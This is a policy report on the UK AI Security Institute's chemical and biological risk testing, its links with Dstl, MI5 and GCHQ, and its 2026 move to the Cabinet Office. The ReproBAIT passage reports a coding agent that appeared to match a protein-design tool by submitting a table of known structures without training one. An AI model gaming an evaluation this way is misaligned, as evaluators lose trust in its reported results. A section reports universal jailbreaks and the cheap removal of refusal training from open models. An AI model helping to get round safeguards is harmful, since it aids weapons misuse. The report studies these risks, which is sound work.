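Participants who had access to models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and a novice would have found these errors hard to spot.

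The institute has also run laboratory studies, and described the results more positively. AISI wrote that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it published no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The model also may not be the cause, since persistent people may both ask it more questions and do better laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in the cell-growing task.

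These findings are compatible. The models of 2025 helped novices write a credible plan, and probably helped them less in carrying one out. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the judgement about carrying out a plan may already be out of date.

### Getting past the safeguards

The danger also depends on how easily someone can make a model answer a forbidden question. AISI tested this by attacking the models' safeguards, and in every system it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Biological misuse was one of the best-defended areas. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A novice would probably take far longer.

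AISI found that safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to get past. It gave no separate time for getting past those on chemical misuse, so it is unclear whether chemistry is as well protected as biology.

Safeguards offer less protection on open models, which anyone can download and alter. A user can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded. AISI cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, a dangerous ability in a well-defended closed model would be available in an open model, without those defences, in less than a year.

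### Results published in 2026

The institute said in 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its blog listed no second edition by 26 October 2026. In 2026 AISI published cyberattack tests of several named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The blog's only posts on chemistry or biology that year both appeared on 26 October and were about specialised design tools. Other results may have appeared elsewhere, such as in the documents that companies release with new models.

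One of the two studies, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), names the models it tested. This joint project of the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents, models that write and run software by themselves, could rebuild scientific design tools. These tools are smaller AI systems that propose new proteins or other molecules. Developers sometimes keep their code private to prevent misuse, but this offers little protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the published paper.

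The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and no internet connection. It made three attempts with the paper's abstract and three with the full text. The researchers compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one performance measure.

Two of the three tools design proteins. The simpler one proposes a sequence to fit a given protein shape. On this tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent of the original's score with the full paper and 101 per cent with only the abstract. The other agents averaged between 77 and 92 per cent with the full paper. No agent clearly rebuilt the more complex tool, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had submitted a table of known structures instead of training a tool. Claude Opus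 5 averaged about 23 per cent with the full paper, and its results varied greatly between attempts.

The attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. The agents may have succeeded partly from memory, because the code for both protein tools is public and may have been in their training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused, so the results do not cover every leading model.

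The third tool, which designs chemical molecules, provides the only chemistry result among these 2026 studies. All four agents rebuilt it with average scores between 99 and 102 per cent of the original's, and they needed only the paper's abstract to do so. The tool's code is private, so the agents probably did not reproduce it from memory. But the score measured only how often the tool produced valid molecules, and the original was already close to the maximum. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not claim that the rebuilt versions were better overall. A valid molecule need not be toxic or possible to make, so the result is weak evidence about chemical weapons.

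The other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested the safeguard of leaving virus data out of a model's training. It found that this weakened the model on virus-related tasks, but that about $80 of further training restored its performance.

### What the institute withholds, and the gap on chemistry

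AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and some information about its methods for them, to prevent misuse. In AISI's early days, techUK (2024) reported that the institute would also keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. A company that knew the test questions could train a model to answer them.

This secrecy prevents outside scientists from judging how closely the hidden tasks resemble steps towards a weapon. They, and any foreign government reading the results, have to rely on the institute's assurance that the tasks are relevant. Scientists also cannot repeat a test on the same model, because the Trends Report does not identify the models. Whatever the rules allow the institute to share with other departments or governments, little of the public evidence would let another country check the findings for itself.

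The institute has published much less about chemistry than about biology. Its published chemistry findings are expert baselines for two kinds of question, a general statement that models were catching up, and the result on the molecule-design tool. It has published no study that gives a success rate for novices attempting chemical work, and no separate scores for chemical planning.

The published results don't establish how much the institute has tested chemistry. AISI described them as a subset of its chemical and biological tests, and said that it continues to assess other abilities relevant to misuse. It may have tested chemistry less, or it may have found more that it considers unsafe to publish. Either way, a British delegate could cite the institute's public work as measured evidence of uplift at biological weapons talks in Geneva, at least for writing laboratory plans, but would have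 no comparable evidence to cite at chemical weapons talks in The Hague.

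## Work with Dstl at Porton Down

To write a good test of weapons risk, the institute needs to know which steps in making a weapon are hard. Much of the government's knowledge about that is at Porton Down, where Dstl studies chemical and biological weapons to defend against them. In February 2025 Kyle announced that the two bodies would assess the risks of frontier AI together. The government's most detailed later account of its biosecurity work, from July 2026, does not name any joint test or study.

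### What Porton Down can add

Dstl can work with live pathogens at the two highest levels of containment. According to Forces News, its level 3 laboratories are for pathogens such as plague and anthrax, and its level 4 laboratories are for the Ebola and Marburg viruses. The AI Security Institute works from an office building on Parliament Square. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, it sought someone who could check computer results against experimental evidence, if necessary through "external wet-lab collaborations". It therefore seems to rely on other organisations' laboratories.

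However, high-containment research is slow compared with AI development. Petra Oyston, a Dstl scientist interviewed in The Biologist's *My Lab Unlocked*, said that the work is tiring and slower than at an open bench, and that her team does not use a technique unless it can find a safe way to do so. By the time a long high-containment study was finished, companies might have replaced the models it tested.

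Most studies of uplift would not need these laboratories. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers harmless materials because nobody would let untrained people handle anthrax. It is hard to know whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one, but someone who has worked with the real agent could judge that in a few days without using a laboratory. Dstl's knowledge is therefore probably more useful to the institute than its laboratories are.

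Some of that knowledge goes back to Britain's own weapons programme. During the Second World War, Porton Down's scientists developed an anthrax weapon and tested it on Gruinard Island in Scotland, which remained contaminated until 1986, according to Dstl. More recent knowledge comes from investigating attacks. After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Dstl identified the nerve agent as Novichok. Its analysis helped doctors treat the victims, and its staff helped clean 14 contaminated sites, according to a UK government case study.

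In the Salisbury case, a laboratory result also reached ministers quickly. Dstl's identification of the nerve agent supported the Prime Minister's statement to the Commons eight days after the attack, although blaming Russia also required intelligence. The OPCW later confirmed the identification. The institute's results would be harder for another body to confirm this way, because they measure how people and models perform, and there is no sample to send to a second laboratory.

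Dstl's facilities matter more in chemistry, where the institute has published least. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, anyone who makes or keeps the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's most restricted list needs a government licence. Dstl has the only licensed UK facility for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. It is also one of the OPCW's designated laboratories, according to the UK government's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) told MPs that Dstl had recently completed a Chemical Weapons Defence Centre costing more than £50 million. The institute would have few other places in Britain to check whether a model's advice on a real chemical agent was correct.

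The government is also expanding the biological side of Porton Down with a new laboratory named after the former foreign secretary Ernest Bevin. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the 2023 strategy, put the laboratory's cost at £580 million, but that figure probably covers more than one building. UKTN's *UK government to invest £580m in new defence technology* (2026) described it as four years of infrastructure funding that includes the laboratory, and UK Defence Journal's *New Porton Down lab to counter biological threats* also placed the laboratory within a wider programme.

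Dstl's other advantage is that its staff can work with secrets. It normally requires at least SC clearance, and it has the secure rooms and computers for such work. But if a Dstl scientist put a question containing secret information about an agent to a model running on a company's own servers, the company would receive the secret. The testers would have to remove the sensitive detail, which might make the question less realistic, or run the model on a secure government system, which would require the company's agreement.

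### What the partnership has involved

Kyle's February 2025 letter mentioned close collaboration with Dstl but named no project. Hogarth was no more specific in a UK government press release that month, where he spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community".

In July 2025 the government reported in its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) that it had set up a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It said this team had also worked with companies on the risks and on the companies' own thresholds. In that entry, the government did not mention Dstl or say which body ran the team. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* placed it in the AI Security Institute, which fits the institute's remit.

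The UK government's July 2026 progress report covers a year of biosecurity work across government, so it is the most likely place for a joint project between the institute and Dstl to appear. It describes no work by the two together. It lists the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report under responsible innovation, an outcome that belonged to DSIT, and gives Dstl a leading part in microbial forensics, which belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

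Microbial forensics means working out where a pathogen came from, including whether someone has engineered it. Dstl leads a consortium of laboratories in this field and has paid universities and companies to develop AI tools for it. The consortium plans to evaluate some of these tools over the coming year. The government did not give the institute a role, although the institute would be an obvious partner for the evaluation because it tests AI.

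The omission is only weak evidence that no joint work is happening. The government warned in a footnote that it could not disclose some of the work for national-security reasons, and any joint work on weapons questions would likely be withheld. The progress report also mentioned quarterly scientific meetings on chemical, biological and radiological security, which people from both bodies might attend, but it did not list the participants.

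The table sets out what the evidence supports for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Evidence that it happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Kyle wrote of close collaboration on dual-use science | Which tests, if any, Dstl helped to design |
| Reviewing questions | Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen credited government experts with helping the institute understand likely misuse | Which departments the experts came from |
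| Laboratory studies | The institute has run some, and its advertisement allows for outside collaborations | Whether Porton Down took part |
| Staff exchange | The AI Security Institute values experience at Dstl and allows for secondments | Whether anyone has moved between them |
| Sharing results | The New York Times reported that certain government agencies see unpublished research | Whether Dstl is one of them |

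Expert advice on the questions is the most likely of these. It costs little and needs no laboratory, and the institute has acknowledged getting such help from somewhere in government. Dstl is the obvious source for questions about weapons agents, although the Home Office and the UK Health Security Agency also have relevant experts. A joint laboratory study is possible, but it would take much more money and time, and a general statement about collaboration gives less reason to assume one.

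### Staff with defence experience

In a job advertisement that closed on 6 September 2026, the AI Security Institute sought a researcher to evaluate specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. It listed Dstl first among places where strong candidates might have worked, followed by the Ministry of Defence, health bodies, universities and companies. It also counted existing SC or DV clearance as an advantage. The advertisement is better evidence of the people the institute wants to hire than of its partnership with Dstl.

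Neither was a requirement, so a candidate from a biotech company could have got the job. The advertisement shows that the institute regards experience of Dstl as useful for this work, but not that anyone from Dstl applied. A recruit from Porton Down would know what defence scientists consider dangerous.

Clearance was a firmer condition, as the successful candidate had to pass Security Check (SC) before starting and then go through Developed Vetting (DV). Studying published protein models would not require DV, so the institute presumably expects the chemical and biological team to handle highly classified material. This could come from Dstl, the intelligence agencies or the institute's own results.

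The team includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts and people with long experience of chemical and biological weapons policy. The New York Times also reported that the institute's staff included weapons inspectors. These people can write and check many questions without Dstl's help. They are less able to replace Dstl when the relevant facts are secret or when only an experiment on a real chemical or biological agent would settle the matter.

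### The National AI Biosecurity Initiative

In October 2026 the government announced a much more visible role for Dstl in AI and biology. The National AI Biosecurity Initiative brings together Dstl, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the UK Health Security Agency, which protects the public from infectious disease and other hazards. They will work with the life sciences industry and a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

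The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. A scientific advisory committee will support it, and the medicines regulator will work with it on how to regulate medicines designed by AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that, at the launch, the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how long the lab's money would have to last.

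HM Treasury put the public cost of the initiative at £165 million. The lab gets £100 million, and the other £65 million is for biosurveillance (monitoring diseases and pathogens) and countermeasures against priority pathogens. The Treasury did not say how much of the £65 million would go to Dstl.

The companies' contributions of up to £200 million are in kind:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
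- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

The credits pay for use of the companies' models at prices the companies set, so they probably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab cannot use them to pay salaries or build a laboratory. Its cash consists of £100 million of public money and any donations from philanthropists, which the government hopes to attract. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also take part, but the government did not state the value of their help.

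The AI Security Institute is not among the initiative's named members. The Cabinet Office mentioned it only as a comparison, saying that the lab, like the institute, would attract technical talent and have enough autonomy to move quickly. Legally, the institute is part of a government department, while the lab will be outside government.

The institute measures what AI could help an attacker do and whether safeguards would stop it, while the lab will build AI tools for people defending against disease, whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. The Treasury funded them separately, and the institute's extra money is for research, technical standards and testing new systems. With the work divided this way, Dstl could advise the institute about threats and use the lab's tools to detect them.

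The boundary may not stay so clear. Part of the lab's mission is to help the UK understand biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, and the institute's chemical and biological team does similar work. The lab may also work with the kind of specialised biological model that the institute was hiring someone to evaluate. A tool that designs proteins for a vaccine could be misused, and somebody should test it before the lab shares it widely. The institute would be the natural choice, but the government did not assign the job to anyone in the launch announcement.

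Dstl's partnership with the institute probably had little to do with Dstl's inclusion in the initiative. The same three agencies were already the core of the Network of National Biosecurity Centres, a programme to renew their laboratories. The government had announced the programme under the 2025 National Security Strategy, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. The Cabinet Office expects the new lab to support these centres. Ministers seem to have added an AI organisation to an existing group of laboratories.

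The initiative does not cover chemical weapons. Its members will collect data on pathogens and develop medicines, and some of that work could eventually inform discussions at the Biological Weapons Convention. The initiative gives the institute no new help with measuring whether AI makes a nerve agent easier to produce. The 2025 partnership is still the most relevant public link with Porton Down for that purpose.

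### Whether a civilian host mattered

DSIT's main weakness as a host was that it was not responsible for the risks the institute was measuring. In January 2026 the department was asked whether the government had set a threshold for dangerous capabilities in AI models, including help with weapons, that would trigger action. Narayan replied that these risks and the thresholds for them were matters for the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence (recorded by Parallel Parliament). DSIT did not set thresholds in other departments' areas. He did not say whether those departments had set any.

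The institute could therefore report that a model had become better at helping people make weapons, but its own department would not decide what to do about it. Dstl was useful for more than its technical knowledge because defence officials were among those who would have to act, and they would probably take a finding more seriously if their own scientists had checked it. If the institute had been part of the Ministry of Defence, those officials would have taken its findings that seriously from the start.

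There is less reason to think that civilian status stopped the two bodies from working together. Oyston said researchers in universities and industry do much of her group's work, which Dstl staff then make useful for defence. Dstl's forensics consortium also includes universities and companies, and its second annual event attracted more than 150 delegates from six countries. A civilian institute staffed by civil servants is a fairly ordinary partner by these standards. When ministers wanted Dstl to work on AI and biology in 2026, they paired it with a non-profit that will be further removed from defence than DSIT has been.

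That comparison applies better to defensive research than to weapons secrets. Much of the new lab's work on vaccines and disease detection could be open, but a test based on a real weapons agent would have to be secret. For secret work, individual clearances and secure systems matter more than which department the institute belongs to. The institute needed those clearances and systems under DSIT and still does.

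Being civilian probably also made the institute more useful to Dstl. It had early access to companies' models and a large group of AI researchers, both of which a defence laboratory might have found harder to get. If the Ministry of Defence had run the institute, some researchers and companies might have shared Khlaaf's worry about frontier AI in defence. But the chemical and biological team has lost part of this recruiting advantage now that it requires DV, because few recent arrivals from abroad meet the residence expectation. The advertisement appeared under the new arrangements, so it does not show whether the team already required DV at DSIT.

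When the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, Dstl stayed in the Ministry of Defence, where it says it is part of the National Armaments Director Group. The institute still has to compete with the armed forces for the time of Dstl's scientists. It now shares a department with the unit that coordinates the biological security strategy, which might make it easier to ask for that time. However, three months after the move, the Cabinet Office launched an AI and biosecurity initiative whose named members included Dstl but not the institute.

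## MI5's AI threat centre and other links to intelligence agencies

Dstl can help the AI Security Institute understand what making a weapon involves, but the intelligence agencies know more about who might want to make one. On 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre in his annual speech on threats to the UK. The centre draws on the institute's experts. The institute also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and an official from GCHQ ran the institute for about a year.

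### What the centre does

The centre is part of MI5. It draws on the institute, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for threats from hostile states. Those two threats led to the biggest shifts in its mission since 9/11, as McCallum (2025) explained in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*.

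The new centre produces "all-source" assessments (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). Its analysts combine secret intelligence with any other useful material, such as published research or a company's account of how people misuse its model. McCallum said the aim was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how the centre would work, he said it would give the government a single version of the truth, because departments might otherwise offer competing views.

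A shared assessment could help the institute's findings reach the people who must act on them. While the institute was in DSIT, Narayan told Parliament that thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities were a matter for four other departments. An MI5 assessment that included the institute's findings would probably influence those departments more than a test result from a science ministry. But a single agreed version can hide disagreement. Some of the institute's results have wide margins of error, and a minister reading a short assessment might see only the conclusion.

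It is not clear what the institute contributes beyond expertise. The public accounts do not say how many of its staff take part, whether they work at MI5's headquarters, or whether they share unpublished test results and take intelligence back to the institute. Khanna also reported that the intelligence agencies are working with the institute to stay ahead of people who want to misuse AI. This work could include advising the agencies on their own use of AI as well as on threats.

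The public basis for the centre is McCallum's announcement. MI5 already has a legal duty to protect national security, so he didn't need a new law to set up the centre. If the institute has a written agreement with MI5 about lending staff or sharing results, neither has published it.

McCallum announced the centre three months after the institute left DSIT, but the centre may have started work earlier. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* gives the launch date only as 2026. Bringing together staff from four organisations usually takes time, so planning may well have begun while the institute was still in DSIT. The institute probably didn't need to move to take part, since the National Crime Agency and the NCSC both contribute and neither belongs to the Cabinet Office.

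### McCallum's warning about biological weapons

McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). In Constantin's slightly broader version, he worried that AI could change the stakes on existing or new biological weapons, whoever made them. The phrase and the concern made headlines, including CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). He said that what he feared had not yet happened.

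The misuse MI5 has seen is more ordinary. McCallum said it had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and he mentioned drones and propaganda. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, the extremism specialist Farah Pandith gave an example of propaganda from 2024, when Islamic State supporters broadcast a news report with an AI-generated presenter after the attack on a Russian concert venue. She thought the new centre made sense, but that McCallum had said too little about how social media algorithms radicalise people.

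McCallum described no plot, so his biological warning seems to rest on what AI might make possible, though MI5 may know of a plot and have kept it secret. He did say that, after 30 years of assessing threats, he was "not easy to alarm".

He also described AI itself as a danger, because people have never faced an actor that can out-think them. The centre's work therefore ranges from drones to AI systems that escape human control, and biological weapons may take up only a small part of its time. The warning was about biology, so it adds nothing to the limited public evidence on AI and chemical weapons.

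### Capability findings and threat assessments

Most of the institute's results are capability findings, which measure what a model can do or how much it helps someone. MI5's centre produces threat assessments, which are judgements about who wants to cause harm, what they can do and how likely they are to try. The best-known British example is the national threat level for terrorism. ProtectUK, the counter-terrorism advice service, explains that the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets this level by considering the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and how soon an attack might come.

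A capability finding applies to everyone who might use a model, nearly all of whom mean no harm, so a minister cannot learn from it whether anyone is attempting what the institute tested. A threat assessment can go out of date the day a company releases a better model, because analysts may have judged a group harmless on the grounds that it lacked the skill to carry out its plans.

Suppose MI5 is watching a small group whose members have no laboratory training but have talked about releasing a poisonous chemical. MI5 would want to know whether a new model helps untrained people with chemistry, and the institute could test that. A finding that the model answers biology questions much better than experts do would hardly matter in this case. If the model helped untrained people a great deal, MI5 would have reason to treat the group as more dangerous, even though its plans had not changed. If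 it helped very little, MI5 could give more attention to other suspects.

AI companies hold some of the missing evidence because they can see what people ask their models. In a September 2026 report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic flagged five cases in which people had used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic did not claim that any of these users intended harm. The institute could assess how much Claude's answers would have helped them, and MI5 could investigate the intentions of any user in Britain if there were grounds for suspicion.

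Threat information could also change whom the institute tests. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies existing expertise. She said that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers, as Constantin reported. If she is right, the institute's published study of novices tested the wrong people, and the institute would learn more by measuring whether a model makes a trained team faster or more reliable.

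Reuters' account of McCallum's speech points towards terrorists, who are more likely to be novices, though they can recruit scientists too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained scientists and still failed to make an effective anthrax weapon. A model that helped such a group troubleshoot might be more dangerous than one that taught beginners the basics. The institute cannot tell from its own tests whether groups of novices or groups with trained scientists are more common today, but MI5 might have some idea.

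The division of labour is less clear when the danger is the AI system itself. MI5 would have no outside group whose intentions it could investigate, so the institute would have to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do without instructions.

### Directors and staff from GCHQ

The institute's founding director, Ollie Ilott, had previously been deputy principal private secretary to the Prime Minister and had led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, a post that included responsibility for the institute.

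Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director, probably in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* broke the news, reporting that he had joined the month before. The institute confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it. At GCHQ he had overseen work on understanding AI threats and adopting AI responsibly. His official biography, *Interim Director*, also mentions leadership during major terrorist incidents.

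Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a further shift from safety towards security and defence, in line with changes at similar institutes abroad. Both readings are reasonable, but neither is evidence of what Beaumont did after the appointment.

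UKTN (2026) reported in August that Beaumont was returning to a previous position at GCHQ. His year at the institute therefore looks much like a secondment, although the public accounts do not call it one. His return may strengthen the institute's link with GCHQ more than his arrival did, because GCHQ now has an official who knows the institute's staff, methods and unpublished work first-hand.

His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute, and founded Look After My Bills, a company that switches households to cheaper energy deals. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been head of safety in the original Taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both were still directors of the institute on 30 November, when it published their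 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute had a director from GCHQ for most of its last year in DSIT. He left soon after the move to the Cabinet Office, and his successor came from technology policy and business. These dates do not fit a simple story in which the move brought the institute closer to the intelligence agencies.

The institute has not published how many of its staff below the directors came from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and the agencies would probably object if it did. GCHQ's director joined the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, before any of these appointments.

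### Joint work on cyber security

The clearest public example of the institute's joint work with an intelligence agency is on incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the day before McCallum's speech, announced that the institute and the NCSC were examining how to respond to such incidents. The government issued the announcement in the names of all three bodies.

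The government is concerned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have prepared for. On the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents of AI systems going rogue might come to light, Constantin reported.

The institute has tested how agents behave and where their safeguards fail, while the NCSC helps organisations deal with real cyberattacks. They could combine this knowledge to decide, for example, who should be able to order a company to shut an agent down, and how to tell whether copies of it are still running elsewhere. The Cabinet Office gave no such detail, and no date for finishing the work.

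A change in the law might later give them more information. The government has so far promised only to consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where a system evades human control. If organisations had to report near misses and the institute could see the reports, it could compare its laboratory results with what happens in practice.

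The Laboratory for AI Security Research is an older link. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced it in November 2024. It was meant to bring together government, university and industry researchers to work on AI and national security. The institute was among the first partners, although it belonged to DSIT rather than the Cabinet Office. In 2025, Kyle promised further work with the laboratory but did not name a joint project.

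### Why the cyber link is better documented

The public evidence is stronger for cyber security than for chemical and biological weapons, though it is still thin.

| Public evidence | Cyber security | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | NCSC, Laboratory for AI Security Research | MI5's centre, Dstl |
| Named joint task | Planning for incidents involving AI agents | None |
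| Money for a shared programme | £8.22 million for the laboratory at its launch | None published |
| Institute's tests of named models in 2026 | Several, on cyberattack | One, on rebuilding scientific design tools |
| Intelligence shared with the institute | Not public | Not public |

This is partly because the NCSC exists to talk to the public. Unlike the rest of GCHQ, it has to tell companies about new threats so that they can protect themselves. MI5 also gives public advice on security, but it has much less reason to describe how it assesses a possible biological attack.

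Publication is also safer in cyber security than in biology. If the institute shows that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in software, companies can look for that flaw and repair it, often within days. There is no equivalent repair when a laboratory step that makes a pathogen more dangerous is published. A vaccine may take months or years, and an attacker could use the description of the step in the meantime.

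Cyberattacks are also common, so the government regularly has to explain what it is doing about them. McCallum described biological misuse of AI as something that hasn't happened yet. Without an incident to respond to, MI5 and the institute could work closely on it for years without needing to announce anything. The fuller public record on cyber security is therefore weak evidence that the cyber link is stronger than the biological one.

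### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Closer work with intelligence agencies could lead the institute to publish less, even if nobody intended that. A test question based on intelligence may reveal what MI5 knows, so the question becomes secret, and often the model's score on it does too. The agency that supplied the intelligence would then have a say in what the institute could publish.

Freedom of information law adds to the problem. Officials can normally withhold information only if an exemption applies, and for many exemptions they must also weigh the public interest in releasing it. The exemption for information that comes from or relates to MI5, GCHQ or the National Crime Agency is absolute, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest. A journalist would therefore find it much harder to obtain results the institute prepared for MI5's centre than results it prepared for its own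 use.

Parliament can still examine the agencies, but mostly in private. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees MI5 and GCHQ, can see secret material, and the Prime Minister can keep sensitive passages out of its published reports. The committee could ask whether the centre's assessments use the institute's findings properly. Independent scientists are better placed to spot a badly designed test, but they would not usually see the evidence.

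The institute's record under Beaumont does little to support the worry. It published its Frontier AI Trends Report a few months after he arrived, and its secrecy about chemical and biological tests began long before then. No second edition of the report had appeared by late October 2026, but that could have many causes, including the change of directors and the move between departments.

The argument for working closely with the agencies is that their information makes the tests more relevant. Without it, the institute's experts have to imagine how an attacker would use a model, and may picture someone who thinks like a scientist. MI5 has caught terrorists using AI, so it may know what they asked, what they misunderstood and when they gave up. The institute could base tests on those attempts and spend less time on dangers that no known group is pursuing. The argument is strong, but outsiders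 have to take it largely on trust because they cannot compare the secret tests with the public ones.

The extra loss of openness is probably small for chemical and biological work, because the institute already keeps its most sensitive tests secret. The loss could be greater in cyber security, where the institute publishes results on named models and GCHQ has its own interests. GCHQ's published policy is to tell companies about software flaws by default, but it sometimes keeps a flaw secret to use it for gathering intelligence. There is no public evidence that GCHQ has ever asked the institute to withhold a weakness that the institute would normally report to an AI company, and no published rule on what the institute should do if that happened.

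## The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the week of 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 20 July that he was considering closing the department and that technology leaders were already objecting. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, explained the decision in a ministerial statement on 21 July, and the Cabinet Office published a fact sheet on 22 July.

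### Where DSIT's work went

Smith said that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", as quoted by Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Ministers wanted to spread this work across government so that it would not become isolated in one department. According to the Cabinet Office, three departments took most of it:

- The business department took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
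- The culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services.
- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It combines 10 Downing Street, a second headquarters in Manchester, and the core Cabinet Office staff who serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The AI Taskforce is part of this office and is responsible for driving the government's overall AI strategy and finding ways for AI to improve growth and public services.

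The institute's position at the centre of government is less clear. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute would move to "the Cabinet Office", and named only the AI Taskforce as part of the new office. Ball, drawing on Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, wrote that the new Number 10 unit would be in charge of both the institute and the taskforce. The difference may matter little from day to day, but a body inside the Prime Minister's office would have a stronger claim on his attention.

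The Cabinet Office described the institute's transfer as part of a "step change" in the use of AI, and moved it together with AI strategy and public-sector adoption. Ministers did not present the transfer as a national-security measure. In the same reorganisation, the Investment Security Unit, which screens business deals for national-security risks, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If Burnham had been gathering security bodies in the Cabinet Office, he would probably have kept the unit there. The institute most likely moved because AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office.

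### The new chain of command

The institute kept the same minister when it changed departments. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, work under Kanishka Narayan, who was the junior minister for AI before the break-up. Narayan now attends Cabinet but is not a full member. In his speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) linked his "seat at the cabinet table" to the government's duty to keep the country safe.

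His other department, business, is trying to attract investment and help innovative firms grow. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the companies the institute tests, as DSIT's ministers had. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much AI policy day to day, because Burnham had divided it among so many departments.

The Prime Minister's adviser on AI is outside this chain of command and does not manage the institute, but supports the AI Taskforce and can take a concern straight to Burnham. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung gave up that job and her post as the institute's chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser on AI "in due course".

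Leung's combination of jobs had been the institute's closest personal link to Downing Street, but it ended ten weeks after the move. She still connects the institute with the Taskforce, but she no longer runs the institute's technical work or advises the Prime Minister full time. Burnikell may partly make up for this because he knows the Cabinet Office. According to his official biography, he worked in its Supply Chains Unit and on the COVID-19 taskforce it ran with Downing Street.

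### The letter of 29 November

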